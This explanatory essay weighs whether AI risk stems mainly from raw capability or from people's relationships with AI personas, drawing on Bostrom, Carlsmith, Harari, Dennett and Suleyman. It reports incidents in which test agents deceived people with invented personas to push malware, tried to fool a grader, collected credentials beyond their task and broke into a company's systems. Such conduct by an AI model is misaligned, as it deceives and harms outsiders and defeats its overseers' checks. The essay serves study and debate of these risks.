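# Is AI risk mainly about raw capability or about social interaction with AI personas?

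## What does it mean to say that AI risk is mainly about capability, or mainly about personas?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) risk examines how AI systems might cause serious harm, from fraud and unhealthy attachment to chatbots up to the loss of human control over the future. Some researchers hold the capability framing, in which risk depends mainly on how far AI outperforms people and what that lets it do, whether or not anyone likes or trusts it. Others hold the social framing and focus on the roles AI plays in people's lives, such as assistant, friend, adviser or apparent person, and on the trust, obedience and dependence that develop around those roles.

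An incident from the summer of 2026 fits both views. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) could break into a practice computer network. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went onto the open internet and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented people to vouch for the change and pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report* of August 4, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no real-world harm.

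Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had spotted the trap and posted a public warning. The agent used two accounts to reply with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Demir told Reuters, in an interview NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he thought his opponent was human because it was so clearly lying to him, and that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by his warning.

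Someone with the capability framing would see this as an agent pursuing a task, and AISI explains it in much the same way. Nobody told the agent to deceive. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible by permitted means. The agent kept searching until some of the methods it found involved people. In the capability framing, the invented engineer was one more tool, and a more capable agent would have better ones. Someone with the social framing would ask why the agent needed that tool. It could write the code, but a person had to approve it, so it invented colleagues whom that person might believe. It also failed for social reasons, because a stubborn student and a cautious maintainer stopped it.

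The case is limited evidence for either side, because there were few events and the testers had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It is also unclear what the agent believed was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

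That last result concerns what a model is disposed to do with its skill, rather than how skilled or charming it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The same model took no such actions in the other 34. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. If those models are at least as capable, as successors usually are, the difference lies in what they are disposed to do.

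### Models, assistants and agents

A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage. It writes by adding these one at a time.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. Learning some chemistry helps the model predict a chemistry textbook, and learning how people flatter, threaten and console one another helps it predict a novel. Pre-training therefore gives the model much of its knowledge and the ability to write in many voices, but no default voice. Given a question, a model at this stage may answer it, or may add four more questions as if completing an exam paper.

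Post-training gives the model a consistent voice. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This second technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) credits it with making conversational systems such as ChatGPT possible. The result is an assistant, a model that reliably answers as a helpful character would. Developers now also reward models for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, so post-training adds to capability as well as shaping how the model answers.

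Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an agent as a model "connected to tools and designed to act across many steps". The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. The same model can be a chat assistant in one product and an agent in another.

### Two senses of "persona"

The enacted persona is the character a model produces when it answers. In most products this is the patient, helpful Assistant, whose traits recur across conversations and affect what the model does as well as how it sounds. Researchers who defend the persona selection model think post-training mostly picks this character out of the many that a model learned to imitate in pre-training. The perceived persona is who or what a user believes the AI to be, such as a friend, an adviser, a partner or a conscious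 being. The two personas need not match. For example, a company may sell a brisk homework helper and discover that some pupils treat it as their closest friend.

The AISI incident involved personas in several senses. Anthropic had trained the agent's underlying character, and the agent then posed as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany. Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker. When he asked Claude for a second opinion, he was relying on an AI as an adviser, which in this case served him well. So "the danger is in the persona" can mean that the trained character is bad, or that people misjudge what they are dealing with. These problems need largely different remedies. A developer can retrain a character, but correcting a mistaken belief requires labels, identity checks or better-informed users.

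"Capability" covers whatever a system can get done, including persuasion, regardless of the character it presents. A model that writes a more convincing argument than a human expert has a capability, even if it uses it in a social setting. Defenders of the social framing must therefore also claim that the same words have more influence from a familiar or trusted voice than from a stranger. Much of the dispute is about whether that is true and how large the difference is.

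### Where the two framings come from

People perceived personas in computer programs long before the programs had much capability to fear. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your", and fitted the rest into a stock reply, so "I am unhappy" might come back as a question about how long the user had been unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which it could keep asking questions with almost no knowledge. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He was disturbed by how readily people took to ELIZA, and he became a critic of his own field.

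Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University tested that kind of observation in experiments, which they described in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one, people worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave the rating on the same computer were kinder than those who gave it on a different computer or on paper, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face. Participants denied that they would do this. Reeves and Nass concluded that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that they are dealing with computers. Later writers have extended the point from single users to whole societies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, argues that a machine with command of language has power over everything people build out of language.

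The capability framing goes back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could improve on itself, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

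Good's argument doesn't require anyone to talk to the machine or like it. Present-day arguments that AI systems could take power from humans start from the same gap in ability, and most of them don't require this either. ELIZA could do very little, yet people confided in it. Each tradition began with a case that lacked what the other emphasises, which may partly explain why the two took so long to meet.

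### Four meanings of "mainly"

Two people can agree on all of this and still seem to disagree over whether the risk is mainly about capability or personas, because "mainly" may refer to cause, size, timing or effort.

"Mainly" can refer to cause, meaning which property produces the harm. In the AISI incident, the agent's plan needed both technical skill and invented people, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. A claim about the main cause is hard to test without comparing cases. One could give equally capable models different characters or roles and see whether the harm changes, then keep the character the same and vary the capability.

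Comparing the risks by size means asking which harm is largest. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to eight thousand. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for an unprecedented event, so people who agree about everything observable can still disagree about which harm is larger.

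Timing concerns only which harm arrives first, and an early harm may be minor. Effort is the practical sense, and concerns where the next million pounds or the next year of a researcher's work would do the most good. The largest problem can still be a poor place to spend that money or time if many people already work on it or if nobody knows what to do about it.

Suppose an adviser in a health ministry has a million pounds to spend on reducing harm from AI. She believes the worst thing AI could do is escape human control once it becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. On some common scale, she puts the expected loss from this at 1,000, and the expected loss from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, at 50. She thinks her million might reduce the larger loss by only 0.01%, or 0.1 on her scale.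 Spent on advice for schools and clinics, it might reduce the chatbot harm by 1%, or 0.5. She can consistently say that capability is the largest risk and that the money should go to personas, since by her own figures it does five times as much good there. A colleague could believe that slow dependence on artificial company is the greater loss, yet be so unsure how to prevent it that he funds tests of AI's hacking ability instead.

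Existing classifications of the debate tend to combine these senses. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under "dominance", whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under "extinction", humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Under "replacement", AI takes over much of the work people do but leaves the basic economic and political order standing. They discuss manipulation and impersonation under this third doctrine. The scheme sensibly sorts people by how much change they expect, but it places the most obviously social harms under the doctrine in which AI changes the least. Someone who thinks manipulation is the likeliest road to a loss of control does not fit neatly into any of the three. Amadori and colleagues do call the boundaries porous, and their extinction doctrine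 includes versions in which people gradually hand over control.

### Where public arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) set out to measure how far people who argue about AI risk in public talk past each other. They took every guest's remarks on AI risk from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form American interview show, and used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. Then they paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the two speakers had settled their other differences.

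On existential risk, the danger of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, the disagreements were mostly about how things work and what will happen. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots and 29 per cent of the premises, while forecasts made up 26 per cent of the roots and 11 per cent of the premises. Present facts made up 19 per cent of the roots and 39 per cent of the premises. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether its failures will be recoverable.

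The debate about AI and human relationships looked different. Causal claims were again over-represented, making up 42 per cent of the roots against 24 per cent of the premises, but forecasts were not. Value judgements and definitions were also somewhat over-represented. That evidence is weak, because the topic supplied only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions and neither excess is statistically significant. Stronger evidence of a difference is that the two sides contradicted each other in only 26 per cent of pairs, compared with 82 per cent on existential risk.

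The people studied are guests on one technology-minded podcast. Language models did most of the reading, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists within each topic, rather than people who fear capability with people who fear personas, so their figures cannot show which fear is better founded. The figures do bear on how far evidence could settle these disagreements. Forecasts about the pace of AI can be checked as the years pass. The disagreement over companionship may take longer to resolve, judging by one pair in the study. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, points to measured reductions in loneliness among users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what lonely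 people were missing, so another trial with the same result would presumably not change his mind.

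## Why do many researchers put capability at the centre?

Most researchers who put capability at the centre do so because of the argument that AI systems could take over, gaining decisive power that humans did not mean to give them and cannot take back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers have mostly kept the steps of the argument but changed its emphasis and the estimated odds of a takeover.

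### From an ordinary goal to a takeover

Suppose a company builds a system to run its warehouses as cheaply as possible. The system makes plans, checks them against its model of the world, and revises them when they fail. Its instructions don't mention acquiring money or computers or staying switched on, but all three would help. With more money it could buy better equipment, with more computing power it could plan further ahead, and if someone switched it off it could not cut costs at all. Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals. They are subgoals that help with almost any final goal, so very different systems would tend to adopt them.

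That is dangerous only if the final goal is one that people would want to stop. Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, so a very intelligent system need not have worthwhile goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it should win.

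Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that developers know how to give an AI a good goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they stress that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, training for the behaviour they want without choosing the motives that result. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that uses contraception and invents calorie-free sweeteners. They think a system trained to be helpful could likewise end up with an odd goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

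A weak system with odd goals would only be a nuisance, so the argument also depends on a gap in ability wide enough that people cannot reliably outplan the system or notice what it is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a game of chess against a far stronger program, where a spectator cannot predict the moves but can predict who will win. Others point out that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, who are cleverer but not stronger. Carlsmith finds the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but imperfect, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas people have a say in how they build AI.

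Companies then have to give the system the means to act, and they have good commercial reasons to do so, because a system that can plan is more useful with access to accounts, code and machinery, and more profitable in many copies. If its goals conflict with theirs and it understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well while they can correct it and to stop once they can't. Good behaviour in testing would then be weak evidence of good behaviour later. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup as an AI system might.

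### Carlsmith's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares think the disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Carlsmith, who wrote his report while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

Carlsmith's premises concern systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power would do for them. This bar is lower than superintelligence, because the systems need not beat people at everything.

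| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product | Does it require a relationship with the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | No |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | No, though misplaced trust would help |
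| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause very large harm, say over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | No |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | No, though human helpers are one route |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and said he would add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned readers not to rely on the figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

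The last column of the table is not part of Carlsmith's report, but his reasons for each number make it fairly easy to fill in. He expects strong incentives in premise 2 because planning is useful for many jobs. Demand for artificial friends could add to those incentives, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Premise 3 comes closest to the concerns of the social framing, since somebody has to find a dangerous system attractive enough to release. A likeable manner might persuade that person, but the reasons Carlsmith discusses are profit, pressure from a competitor, overconfidence about how well the company can control its product, and active deception by the system.

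People could matter most in premise 5, because a system that has begun to seek power has to keep it while humans try to take it back. Carlsmith notes that the system might by then operate openly, with some people supporting or tolerating it. Premise 6 is a value judgement. He accepts that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI systems, but objects to having this forced on them.

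By the same arithmetic, the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares must lie in premises 3 and 5, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover from a bad start. Someone who put both at 95 per cent and accepted Carlsmith's other figures would get about 29 per cent instead of 5. Someone who instead decided in 2026 that premises 1 and 2 were now certain, and changed nothing else, would get about 10 per cent.

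Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can itself mislead. People hesitate to put any single step above, say, 90 per cent, so each extra step tends to lower the product. They may also fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Carlsmith raises both problems himself. His alternative version with three premises also gives about 5 per cent, but he chose its figures to be consistent with the original, so it isn't an independent check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead restates his premises as claims to compare with evidence. It lists separately the condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which a system would need to know to behave well only while someone was testing it.

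### Social skill as one ability among several

Social skill still matters in the capability framing. Bostrom listed six strategic abilities that could let an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Social manipulation is one of six, so a system that was poor at it could try another route. A system that was good enough at improving its own intelligence might also acquire the other five abilities.

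Carlsmith draws on Bostrom's list to describe how a system might get people to work for it. It could pay them, promise them things, persuade them or threaten them. It could also try to shape political debate, lobby against new rules, or sow mistrust among those who might act against it. Only some of these require anyone to like the system or even to know that it is an AI, since a contractor, for example, might do paid work without asking who the client is.

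Yudkowsky tried to test one of these abilities in isolation. In 2002 people were suggesting that developers could keep a dangerous AI in a "box", a computer whose only outside connection was a text channel. He thought the AI would persuade someone to let it out. He played the AI in typed conversations of at least two hours, and a volunteer who was confident of resisting played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer real-world bribes. He won the first two games and one of three later games played for larger stakes.

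The AI was released in three of the five games. A human played the AI, the other players had volunteered for the challenge, and Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts private. The games suggest that some people who feel sure they would never release the AI can end up doing so within an evening. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether argument, pressure or some kind of rapport led to the releases, and knowing that would help to decide between the two framings. Later persuasion experiments are better evidence on this because they used real AI systems and many more people.

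The box scenario has also turned out to be a poor guide to how AI systems would escape. In the most serious case so far, the systems did not have to persuade a human gatekeeper to do anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

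METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

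The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had no proper way to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag through a shortcut. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the grader.

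OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI says a primary reason was to look up solutions, though it also describes how much effort the agents put into second-guessing the grader. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing mark. OpenAI's own version of the grader never made the check they were guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing.

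The agents persuaded one another, and no user's attachment to an AI persona played a part. METR describes "recruiters" that pressed other agents to run experiments that would benefit the group but were likely to ruin those agents' own chances. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR reports that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

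The finding most relevant to the takeover argument is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. That looks a lot like the pursuit of instrumental subgoals, but there is a less dramatic reading. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during training that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded them. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal supports this reading, arguing that the agents had learned to cheat and then applied the habit to impossible tasks with safeguards switched off, and that there is little evidence they acted of their own volition.

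The two explanations for the intrusion at Hugging Face lead to different predictions. If the agents were acting on a bad habit learned in training, developers may be able to remove it by catching the cheating and no longer rewarding it. If the agents seek access because they can work out that access helps, the behaviour should return whenever a capable system has a hard enough goal. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

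The incident shows much less about the later steps of the argument. Neither report describes an attempt to gain lasting power over people. The agents interfered with one another, crashed some of their own runs, and had not found a general method of fooling the grader by July 13, when METR's evidence ends. Many of the runs stopped on July 12 for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access the next day. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

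OpenAI responded more slowly, noticing suspicious activity only on July 19, after agents had gained administrator control of one of its own research clusters. In its report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The Breakthrough Journal essay replies that every high-profile incident has come from settings designed to test a model's limits. That is a fair point about the missing safeguards, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the incident, which makes it harder to treat the behaviour as peculiar to experimental models.

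Carlsmith had expected warning shots of this general kind. They are one reason he is far from certain of premises 4 and 5, because a frightening failure gives people a chance to change course.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The takeover argument depends on ability turning into power, and several critics think this happens far less readily than the argument assumes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think humans owe their power mainly to tools and organisations rather than to brainpower, and that AI will add to those tools. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI.

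Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to be slow, because new methods have to become products and then workplaces have to reorganise around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the buildings and the work. They cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

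Carlsmith had already conceded part of this, noting that a lone, uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology. He answers that AI systems could also form groups and use technology. The Hugging Face incident is a small example, since METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

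It also counts against one part of the slow-diffusion argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than while companies develop it, but OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't restrain an agent that gets onto the internet during a test. It does limit how much such an agent could take over, because people still run most of what matters. The objection is therefore stronger against premise 5 than against premise 4.

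A second version of the objection starts from politics. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, observes that the most intelligent politicians are not the ones with the most power or the most devoted followers. It adds that an AI clever enough to want to survive would see that it needed people to pay for its servers and repair its cables, and would expect them to fight back if attacked. The essay forecasts domestication, in which AI systems reward their human partners and people come to depend on the systems.

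Defenders of the capability framing can answer that politicians differ too little in intelligence to show much about what would happen with a much wider gap. They can also say that winning followers is itself a capability, and Bostrom and Carlsmith both count it as one. The second answer risks being circular, because if "capability" includes whatever wins power, the more capable side wins by definition. Carlsmith partly avoids this problem by defining intelligence through particular skills, such as planning, learning and communicating, and not as success in general. How much power those skills would bring is then an open question.

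The point about servers and cables is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone early on, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover. The Mercatus essay assumes that an advanced AI would acquire resources and resist being shut down. People who were comfortable but could no longer change the arrangement would still have lost control. The essay's scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment, where the roles people give to AI matter much more than they do in Carlsmith's calculation.

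### Is superintelligence within reach?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, disputes an earlier step in the argument. In September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within years, he replied that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that AI will solve the problem by improving itself as a story that futurists have told since I. J. Good first told it in the 1960s.

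Newport expects harm, but "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which he blames on the companies' obsession with superintelligence. He calls OpenAI's July tests reckless and compares them to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would finish the course.

One of his readers objected that progress in 2026 had been too fast for such confidence, and pointed to ARC-AGI-3. This test puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments, where they have to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. Humans can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent. In September, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with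 additional features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. The Foundation does not claim that the model has general human-level intelligence.

So a sceptic can no longer cite that kind of puzzle as beyond current AI, but the result doesn't show that superintelligence is near. The same summer, METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in breaking into a major company's systems, to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. METR found the copies' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

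Newport's essay doesn't say which innovations are missing, so it is hard to know what result would change his mind. He may well be right that language models alone will not reach superintelligence, but that would be a stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Carlsmith. Carlsmith's argument only requires systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as hacking.

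### From test scores to danger

Even exceptional performance on a cognitive task leaves most of the case that AI could cause human extinction unproven. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction as the end of a chain in which each step needs its own evidence. For a sudden catastrophe, something hazardous must first have serious effects in the real world and spread widely. People must then fail to stop it and, finally, fail to recover. Performance on the task may bear on the early steps, but the later ones need separate evidence because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could survive and adapt even after an enormous disaster.

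They describe the balance between AI and its overseers as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control(t) for the ability of developers, governments and others to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap increases whenever capability grows faster than control, but that doesn't necessarily mean danger. Suppose, on an invented scale, that capability rises from 10 to 20 while control rises from 15 to 22. The gap goes from −5 to −2, so control is still ahead. If control had started at 5 and kept pace with capability, the gap would have stayed at 5 and people would have been in danger throughout. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula as a way to organise questions rather than to calculate a result.

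They do not dismiss the capability framing, because they also think AI could escape adequate control without surpassing humans in every field. The July attack fits that description. Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, but by then the attack had caused real effects and spread through several of the company's clusters.

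## Why do others put social roles and relationships at the centre?

Other researchers worry more about AI systems that people like, trust or regard as a person than about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which did not need anyone to like them. At least four arguments lead to this view. They start from different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Artificial friends and counterfeit people

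In an essay for The Economist in April 2023, Harari argued that social media companies had spent a decade competing for people's attention and that AI was moving the competition to intimacy. A close friend can change someone's mind about how to vote, which is more influence than a video feed has by shaping what they watch for an evening. Harari's example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot was sentient, said so in public and lost his job. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, but was interested that he had risked a well-paid job for the chatbot's sake.

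The argument works only if people are easier to influence when they feel close to the source, and if machines can produce that closeness cheaply for millions of people at once, whether or not the machines feel anything. Somebody must also want to use the influence, such as a company, a government or eventually an AI with its own aims.

Romance fraud supports the claim about influence, since the fraudster doesn't love the victim either. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites City of London Police figures that victims lost £94.7 million to it in a year, and studies in which people took advice more readily from someone they felt emotionally connected to. A human fraudster can keep up only so many affectionate conversations, but a chatbot has no such limit. Character.AI, which hosts companion chatbots, reported in 2024 that it received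 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned with deception. In The Atlantic in May 2023, he called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. Forged notes harm even people who never accept one, because everyone becomes warier of genuine notes. Dennett thought counterfeit people would similarly weaken the trust democracy depends on, since people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. He wanted heavy legal penalties for making or passing on counterfeit people, and hidden marks that devices could detect, like those that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

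Such marks would help a lot against impostors. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cloned voice that phones a relative and asks for money in an emergency. The scam depends on fooling the relative for a few minutes, so a reliable warning would stop it. Marks would help less with companion chatbots, because their users usually know what they are talking to. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy when she talked to it. Harari also proposed requiring AI to disclose that it is AI, but his own argument suggests that an artificial friend could keep most of its influence after doing so.

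The best reason to doubt Harari is that influence over individuals does not necessarily give anyone power over a society. Priests, presenters and advertisers have long had people's trust, and they have tended to push people in different directions. Rival chatbots might do the same, though that would be less reassuring if most people confided in products from two or three companies. Kirk and colleagues add that research on AI and political persuasion has mostly tested single conversations, which may understate the effect of a relationship lasting many months. They may be right, but longer experiments are needed to show whether that effect is large.

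### When an AI seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries about what people will come to believe about the chatbot itself. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness but has no inner experience. In August 2025, he thought developers could build one within a few years, mostly with existing technology. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long memory of its user, which it would draw on to talk consistently about itself and its experiences. It would also appear to have desires, and would set goals and act on them with little supervision.

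People judge whether others are conscious by their behaviour, because they cannot observe another mind directly. Suleyman argues that some people would therefore judge an AI conscious if it behaved as though it were, and that no accepted test could prove them wrong. Since people connect consciousness with rights, some users would conclude that their AI could suffer or had a right to stay switched on, and would campaign for its legal protection. He expects this to worsen delusions and dependence, divide societies that already argue bitterly over rights, and draw concern away from humans and animals. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have campaigned to keep that model running, which is a weaker demand than giving it rights.

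Suleyman wants developers to stop AI from claiming feelings, suffering or a wish for independence, and to build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement. He insists that a seemingly conscious AI will exist only if somebody engineers it. But he also says that memory, planning and autonomy make AI more useful, so companies will probably build most of the ingredients. He expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to combine them, in which case good conduct at the large companies would not be enough.

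Removing the talk of feelings might not prevent attachment either. Leibo and colleagues recount how American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their units' robots names and battlefield promotions, mourned them, and risked their own lives to protect them, even though the soldiers knew the robots could not suffer.

Researchers who study AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to take into account, raise a different objection. Suleyman calls the debate about real AI consciousness "a distraction" for now, and work on model welfare premature and dangerous. Robert Long, who leads the non-profit Eleos AI, shares his worry that conscious-seeming systems will manipulate people emotionally. But Long and other welfare researchers don't think anyone can deal with that problem while ignoring whether the systems are conscious. A company that tells a user she is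 deluded to believe its AI is conscious needs grounds for saying so, and a government would need grounds for its response to a campaign for AI rights.

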